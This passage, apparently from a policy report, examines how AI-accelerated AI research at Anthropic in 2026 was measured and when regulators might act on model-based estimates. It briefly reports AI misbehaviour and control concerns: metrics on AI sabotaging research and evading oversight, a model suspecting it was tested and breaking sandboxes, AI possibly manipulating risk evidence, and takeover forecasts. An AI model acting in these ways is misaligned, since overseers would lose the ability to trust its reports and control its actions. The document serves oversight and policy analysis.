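Asking researchers how much AI helps them may not solve these problems, even though they see the whole job. The main reason for doubt is METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

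Someone who relied on those reports would have estimated a speed-up of 1.25x when it was actually about 0.84x. An error that large would hide an early signal such as 1.1x or 1.3x.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on a small group of developers who already knew the code well and needed help least, so it does not show that AI slows developers down today. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data on how AI accelerates developers. METR also found the experiment harder to repeat, because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out. Experiments like this are the cleanest way to measure the tools' effect, but they get harder to run as the tools improve. The omitted tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so the comparison would tend to understate the benefit.

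Self-reports are still in doubt, even though the slowdown has ended. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Better access only partly solves this. According to Globaia, even after METR's later study inside Anthropic, the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

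### A fuller set of metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper written largely at GovAI. They consider each metric weak alone but think several together can make up for one another's faults.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by mixed teams; how often a company's oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
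| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review; incidents in which AI systems subverted real research |
| Company structure | Number, seniority and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

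Several of these match the quantities in the first table. Repeating the comparison of people, AI and mixed teams with each new model would give something close to the recursive gain, although recruiting skilled participants is expensive and their abilities vary. The defect figures are relevant to operational closure. The yearly fall in computing power is close to Burtsev's measure of speed, so its trend would change only after progress had accelerated. None of the fourteen covers the length of the development cycle or the transfer of improvements between companies, so a regulator watching for a threshold would have to add both.

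Chan and colleagues also want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They would be seriously concerned if companies used AI in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increased, whether or not progress was speeding up. Some of Anthropic's September figures bear on this gap. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and its monitoring blocked roughly one agent decision in 47,000. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety work.

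Some of the metrics are easy to collect because companies already know their headcount, how they use their chips and what they spend. These figures are ambiguous, however. Computing's share of research spending should go up as AI replaces staff, but it also goes up if chips get more expensive or the company trains a larger model. The defect figures are more informative but take the most work to collect, because a company has to tag AI-generated output and trace what later went wrong with it.

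Companies have commercial reasons to keep much of this private, and they can leave out weak results. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published as industry-wide totals, on matters such as AI's role in major decisions and how computing power is used. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and chip use from public sources. OpenAI itself says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

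Even with complete reporting, officials would still have to decide what number is too high. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its metrics would trigger limits, and Chan and colleagues offer no clear cut-off either. An automation share probably can't provide a cut-off by itself, because research that is 80 percent automated could be moving five times as fast or be held back by a shortage of chips.

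## How early was the acceleration of 2026 detected?

The events of 2026 were the first real test of the claim that warning comes late. METR dates the start of an acceleration at Anthropic to around October 2025, and it published its estimate of the acceleration's size about thirteen months later, on 5 November 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic released several estimates, but outsiders could check very little of the evidence behind them.

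### The February risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and anything less capable were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. If METR's later dating is right, progress at the company had already been unusually fast for about four months.

METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Evidence that arrived after the model's release persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a major field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. It recommended a larger survey with finer response options, and more leading indicators.

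Much of Anthropic's case relied on nonpublic evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among that evidence, so the company was already looking for a speed-up. But the published argument was mostly about whether a model could automate research outright. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model that the review did not cover.

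### Anthropic's estimates from April to October

In its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, Anthropic estimates how much its progress has accelerated. It uses AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic plots each model's score against time, picks an earlier model as the breakpoint, and fits one straight line before it and another after it. The acceleration multiplier is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, it ranged from 1.86x to 4.28x, depending on the breakpoint.

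An invented example shows why the range was so wide. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a new model lands 7 points above the trend. Compared with a model from four months earlier, it gains 12 points, or 36 a year, which is 2.4x the normal rate. Compared with a model from eight months earlier, it gains 17 points, or 25.5 a year, which is 1.7x. The estimate therefore depends on which earlier model is used, and only later models can show whether the higher rate continues. Mythos Preview's score was also less certain because most of the tests in the index were too easy for it.

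Signals from outside the company were no easier to interpret that spring. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at 8x a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

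In August, Anthropic published another risk report, in which it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97x. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little indication of how close to twofold the company thought the speed-up was.

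In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is set at a doubling of speed. METR also concluded that the report's public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

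Two more system cards came out in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives the figure for Claude Opus 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure for Haiku 5.5.

| 2026 | Document | Acceleration multiplier | Public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86x to 4.28x | Yes |
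| August | Risk report, public version | Less than 2x | Yes |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2x, perhaps more | No |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x | Yes |
| October | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | Yes |
| November | METR's assessment | About 2x | Conclusions, but little of the evidence |

The public documents gave a wide range in April and then a series of figures below 2x. They did not show a month-to-month rise, partly because they covered different sets of models and some gave only a lower or an upper limit.

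### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Anthropic began the assessment process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR staff carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements, staffing and computing figures, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information.

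METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, a 1.9-fold increase.

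The uncertainty depends on which sources of error one counts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.9x figure runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. Different ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and the figure falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes models from other laboratories (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). After weighing all the evidence, including the redacted parts, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is the most useful for a government because it reflects METR's judgement about the real speed of progress, and covers more than the error in one fitted line.

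The 1.9x figure is also an average over a year. If the speed nearly doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, the present multiplier is about 1.9x. If it climbed steadily from 1x throughout the year, it had reached 2.8x by the end. A straight line fitted to a year of scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the specific evidence. METR guessed that AI use caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Eighty percent of an extra 0.9 is 0.72, so the acceleration from AI use would be about 1.7x.

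Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company as much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported working 3 times as fast with AI but said the value of their work rose only 1.4x to 2x.

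A figure like 12x is still not absurd. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

- **Software progress.** AI capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If each normally provides half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software normally provides two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.
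- **Research labour.** Software progress needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4x to 9x.
- **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new speed. After several months of this, she puts it at perhaps 10x.

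Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. If labour accounted for two thirds of software progress, for instance, a threefold speed-up would need only about 5 times the labour. The match with the Slack polls therefore only weakly supports either number. It does show that a company can make its researchers many times more productive and still only double its overall speed.

METR also found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that AI would soon do more of the work on its own.

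McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a real drawback of transparency if the danger is acceleration itself. As he said, Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models.

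### Why released models hid the bend

Outsiders could plot only the models that Anthropic had released. thezvi notes that someone using only those models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. METR could also include three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Adding them raised the estimate from the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9x.

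The later models matter because a single jump and a faster trend can produce the same gain over a year. At the old rate of 15 points a year, a jump of 14 points brings the year's gain to 29 points, the same as if the rate had nearly doubled. In the six months after the jump, the old rate would add another 7.5 points and the faster rate 14.5. With only a few models released in those six months, the difference is easy to miss.

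Even with the unreleased models included, the two explanations can be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but the continuing part would be smaller. The replotting also suggests that Anthropic's unreleased models were not far ahead. Two of them share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Outsiders mostly lacked the scores from the last few months, and companies could report those to a government without releasing anything.

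### Who was surprised

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research yields diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Most of the project's staff changed their minds, although some disagreement remains. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported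 that its forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company would choose such a system over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. The group calculated that a 1.7x acceleration attributable to AI was five months ahead of its own 2025 scenario. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given about a 4 percent chance to the kind of speed-up that METR measured.

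Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that gradual progress would give people good warning, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If he is right, the danger would come before the four-year doubling of the world economy that he had expected first, and governments would have had no warning from growth statistics.

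Most of these revisions came from people reading METR's finding, so they do not independently confirm it. They do show that specialists who had expected an AI-driven acceleration for years, and who were tracking the public data closely, failed to see how large this one was. Thezvi thinks they should have revised their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. He also thinks that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

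### What the sceptics dispute

METR lists three ways it could have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. AECI consists mostly of tasks with easily verified answers, and AI systems may be improving faster at these than at vaguer work. And Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 20 points a year, for example, 29 points is an acceleration of only 1.45x.

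METR also gives reasons the error could run in the other direction. Some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, more automation could speed up research again, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

An earlier acceleration in public data is a reason to be cautious about causes. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023 onwards. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a new kind of model can double the speed of such an index, whether or not AI is doing more of the research.

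The most direct challenge to METR's 80 percent came on 28 November. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's attribution leaves out the compute that researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to the compute that trains the final model. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which

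$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale). Applying this to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, which agrees with his conclusion that AI's share is below half. The AI-attributable acceleration would then be about 1.4x instead of 1.7x.

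This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on how much research compute the company actually added. There is also a dispute about what counts as caused by AI, because Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips if AI had not made them more useful. Whether the acceleration depends on more chips still matters for what comes next. Chips cost money and take time to obtain, so an acceleration that needs ever more of them is easier to limit than one that needs only better models.

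Some critics doubt imminent full automation more than the 2x itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He had already argued in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

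Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published anything as detailed. His findings and METR's can both be true, since an assistant that reliably finishes only short tasks can still make a researcher much faster. But if AI still cannot handle long, messy projects, it may take longer to go from assisting researchers to replacing them than the AI Futures Project now thinks.

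### How late the warning was

Some of the thirteen-month delay was unavoidable. When scores rise by 29 points a year instead of 15, they move away from the old trend by a little over one point a month. If individual models scatter around the trend by about 3 points, the gap takes about five months to reach 6 points, or twice the scatter, a common standard for ruling out chance. The earliest solid detection would then have been around March 2026. On that assumption, the remaining eight months went on getting access, analysing the data and publishing the results, and an outside assessor with permanent access could have saved much of that time.

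The warning also depended on Anthropic's decision to invite METR in. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and a company could have chosen to keep such data private.

Whether the November warning came too late depends on what happens next. Lifland worries that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. If he is right, a law that takes 22 months, as New York's did, would come too late. But the warning did precede any runaway, since progress was then about twice as fast as before and people still directed the research, with AI mostly assisting them.

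A doubling does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold, either. In Burtsev's model, suppose that the chips and staff a company devotes to research grow at a steady rate *g*. If R is constant and below one, and we ignore the delay, the speed of progress settles at

$$v = \frac{g}{\sigma(1-R)}$$

With no feedback, R is zero and the speed is *g*/σ. At R = 0.5, the speed stays constant at twice that. An AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x corresponds to an R of about 0.41, and 3x to 0.67. METR's whole range is therefore consistent with a feedback loop that makes research much faster but never compounds.

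It also fits a loop that has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's rapid scenario, where R is 3.75 from the start, progress takes about 2.7 years to double in speed. The earlier test of research productivity would distinguish the two cases. If Anthropic's added chips and staff would have raised its speed by more than 1.9x over the year on their own, R averaged below one. That seems quite likely for a company whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. METR saw the staff and compute figures, but the public version omits too many of them for anyone else to do the calculation.

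## When should an estimate from a model be enough to act on?

Anthropic has the staff and compute figures that METR could not publish. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. The announcement appeared in an amendment to its share prospectus, the document investors read before buying shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached this view "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

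The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The prospectus statement relies at least partly on a model-based estimate, meaning a figure for the present or future state of the feedback loop that comes from a model and its assumptions instead of direct observation. (The "model" here is a set of equations or a fitted trend, not an AI system.)

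### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for its AI models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to this. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

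- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
- The doubling has to hold against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the fastest rate it has seen in that situation over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
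- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate gives an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) in a year.

Both of Anthropic's statements can be true because the system card covers one released model, whereas what the company expects can include models it has not finished. The estimated acceleration was also already close to 2x. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, gives a current estimate of 1.88x, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62x to 2.28x. If the extra speed above 1x doubled every 12 months, the multiplier would go from 1.88x to 2x in a little over two months. If it doubled every five months, as in the faster illustration earlier, that would take about four weeks.

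Even so, thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. He points out that 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data gave 2x or more, and that METR had just published an estimate of 1.9x. He is right that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling, but two thirds of the fits came out below 2x, so "probably not yet" was a fair best guess. A best guess may still be the wrong standard for a safety decision, since people take precautions against many things that probably won't happen.

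The threshold also measures speed rather than the reproduction number, and the two do not always rise together. In July, Anthropic considered a case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are fading. It decided that this would not count. Burtsev's weak scenario is such a case, so its compounding would never trigger the threshold. In the opposite case, a steady R of 0.5 doubles the speed of progress without compounding, and the last condition on the list should exclude it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

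The determination had few immediate consequences. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. Its policy now requires an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and has significant redactions. The policy does not require the company to halt development simply because it has met the threshold.

Allowing expectations to count makes sense given Anthropic's record. In its original prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

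However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than data. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner notes that Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material the company had removed from METR's public report.

### The available estimates

The most useful public calculation comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another:

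$$r \times s \times k > 1$$

- The return to research, *r*, is the long-run gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company can reach the same capability with less training compute.
- The second elasticity, *s*, is how much a one percent rise in AI capabilities adds to research effort.
- The third, *k*, is how much a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds to AI capabilities.

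Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the paper finds that the product exceeds one if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. The paper therefore concludes that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

Research productivity would have to double about every five points, but it has been doubling about every eight, so the product is roughly 0.6. If 0.6 is treated as a reproduction number, feedback would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is above METR's central estimate of the part AI caused, but not far above it.

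The calculation depends on how much each new model adds to productivity, so a high level of productivity proves little. The Slack polls at Anthropic are weak evidence but a useful example, because the reported figure had doubled to 12x. If the two polls were four months apart and the index was rising by 29 points a year, productivity doubled over about ten points. That is a gain of about 7 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

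The elasticities can also change. If a shortage of chips limits experiments, better AI adds less to research effort and *s* falls. AI may also speed up the parts of development where results are easy to check, such as running models more cheaply, and help much less with designing new architectures. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails as the parts AI helps less become the bottleneck. But better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, and this could make an acceleration self-sustaining even if the software loop alone could not.

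In a more extreme case, the condition depends only on the first elasticity, *r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so the product of *s* and *k* is one and the condition becomes *r* > 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought considered this case using a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* is above one is about 58 percent.

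That is close to even odds, and it applies only once AI has taken over all the research. If research also depends on a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, the threshold for *r* is higher. With the 55 percent weight on labour from Tadepalli's model, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research effort by only 46 percent, so *r* would have to exceed about 1.8.

Better data could narrow the range, but the public figures are poor. Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading companies grew two to three times a year, that chips grew 3.3 times a year, and that wages were about a third of the cost of developing a model. Together these imply that research effort roughly tripled each year. The answer then depends heavily on which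 published estimate of efficiency one picks:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Pretraining, the first main stage of training, at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3x | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5x | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10x | The whole development process | 2.1 |

These numbers are rough because headcounts include people who do no research and estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI researchers, the most important input once AI does the research. Companies could fill most of these gaps by publishing a breakdown of their research spending and the growth of their algorithmic efficiency.

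### A worked decision

An estimate this uncertain can still be enough to act on, depending on the downsides of acting, what acting would prevent, and how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the loop is near the threshold. They have an indicator, such as a calculation like the one above, with 80 percent sensitivity, which means it gives a signal in 80 percent of the cases where the loop really is near. It also gives a false signal in 30 percent of the cases where it isn't. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a signal is

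$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.3}=0.40$$

and if there is no signal, it falls to about 7 percent.

Suppose that failing to act when the loop is near causes a loss of 100 units, and that acting prevents all of it. An action that itself causes a loss of 10 units is worth taking when the probability that the loop is near is above 10 percent. Whether to take it then depends on the indicator, because 40 percent is above that level and 7 percent is below it. An action with a loss of 5 units is worth taking whatever the indicator shows, and one with a loss of 50 units is never worth taking. The table gives the expected total loss for each approach.

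| Cost of acting | Always act | Never act | Follow the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **5** | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | **8** |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | **12** |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | **16** |
| 50 | 50 | **20** | 24 |

For actions that cost between about 7 and 40 units, the indicator helps even though it is wrong fairly often. It is most valuable when the choice would be closest without it. For an action that costs 20 units, the indicator saves 8, so officials should be willing to spend up to 8 units to have it. A law requiring companies to report the data behind the estimate might be a good first investment.

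Officials also don't need to agree on the starting probability to agree on when to act. With this indicator and an action that costs 10, everyone who puts that probability between about 4 and 28 percent should act on a signal and hold off without one.

### Setting the trigger

Officials can choose how readily the indicator gives a signal. A loose trigger could catch 95 percent of real cases but give a false signal in 60 percent of the others. A signal would then raise the probability to 28 percent, and the absence of one would lower it to 3 percent. Because 3 percent is low enough to skip even the action that costs 5 units, the indicator becomes useful for low-cost measures. A strict trigger might catch half of the real cases and give a false signal in 5 percent of the others. A signal would then raise the probability to 71 percent, which is enough to justify the action that costs 50 units.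 Low-cost measures should therefore start at a loose trigger and high-cost measures at a strict one.

If the 32 fits out of 100 in Anthropic's system card are treated as a 32 percent chance that progress had already doubled, that chance is too low to call the threshold met but high enough to justify any measure that costs less than about a third of the loss it prevents. The right probability for this decision could be quite different, because the fits capture only statistical error and a doubling doesn't prove that the loop is near its threshold. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

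Waiting for better evidence can be right if late action still works. Suppose the officials who have just had a signal put the probability that the loop is near at 40 percent. Acting now would prevent the whole loss of 100 units, while waiting would tell them for certain whether the loop is near. If acting after that would prevent only 30 percent of the loss, they should act now if the action costs less than 40 units, the same threshold as if they had no second chance. If late action would still prevent 90 percent of the loss, they should act now only if the cost is below about 7 units. The case for relying on an early estimate is therefore strongest for measures that soon become much less effective if delayed, such as securing an AI model before anyone steals it.

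Making the first step easy to undo has a similar effect to making it less burdensome, as the earlier example of a rule that officials could repeal after a year showed. For example, a temporary cap on the computing power that AI agents use for research would impose little burden if officials lifted it when the signal faded. That depends on somebody reviewing the cap, so the rule should lapse on a set date unless officials renew it.

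Several estimates are better than one, as long as they are independent. If two independent indicators of the quality above both give a signal, the probability rises to 64 percent. If neither does, it falls to 2 percent, and if only one does, it is 16 percent. But two indicators that rely on the same data may be little better than one, and with complete overlap the probability after two signals is still 40 percent. The estimates available in 2026 overlap a lot. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both Anthropic and METR use Anthropic's internal version of it. Cunningham also works at METR. An estimate from records of research spending would add more than another trend line fitted to the same test scores.

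Nobody can yet say how sensitive a real indicator is, because no loop is known to have crossed the threshold. Analysts could test indicators on simulated data from models such as Burtsev's, adding realistic noise and counting how often each indicator signals in time. These tests would not show whether the model itself is accurate.

### Can interested parties tune the model?

A common objection is that whoever runs a model with this many uncertain inputs will get the answer they want. The table of values for *r* supports this. Both the 2.5x and 10x estimates come from published research, so someone who wanted to calm officials could choose 2.5x and report a return of 0.8, while someone who wanted to alarm them could choose 10x and report 2.1.

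The companies also have strong, conflicting interests. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes closing the research loop as the company's core business plan, and a company selling shares has a reason to tell investors that the plan is working. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October. Lawyers who draft a prospectus also tend to list every conceivable risk, because investors can sue over an omitted one. But admitting a doubling brings extra duties under Anthropic's policy and perhaps new regulation. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under 2x, since the early version METR tested was better at AI research. He gives no direct evidence, and Anthropic announced a day later that it had met the threshold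 anyway.

Officials can make an estimate a better basis for action by fixing the equations, data sources and trigger before the numbers come in, and by requiring companies to report the full range of results instead of one favourite figure. Someone without a stake in the result can also run the calculation. METR did something like this when it checked Anthropic's August risk report against the company's private figures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises the company's risk reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

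If an estimate is discredited, officials should return to the probability they held before, not to zero. Suppose bias doubles the indicator's false signals, from 30 to 60 percent, so that a signal raises the probability only to 25 percent and no signal lowers it to 11 percent. Officials should then take the action that costs 10 units whatever the indicator shows, and should not take an action that costs 50 in either case, so the indicator is useless for both decisions. The objection is therefore a good reason to ignore a biased estimate, but it is not a reason to wait unless waiting was already the better choice. It has more force when the starting probability came from the same kind of model, as the 58 percent figure for *r* did. The broader objection that nobody can test the premises behind any of these probabilities needs a separate answer.

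AI systems may become interested parties too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also expects that, past the threshold, AI may do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and wants analysts to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Estimates of the feedback loop should therefore include some figures that the systems under study can't easily influence, such as chip purchases, electricity bills and payroll.

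## How do commitments made in advance work?

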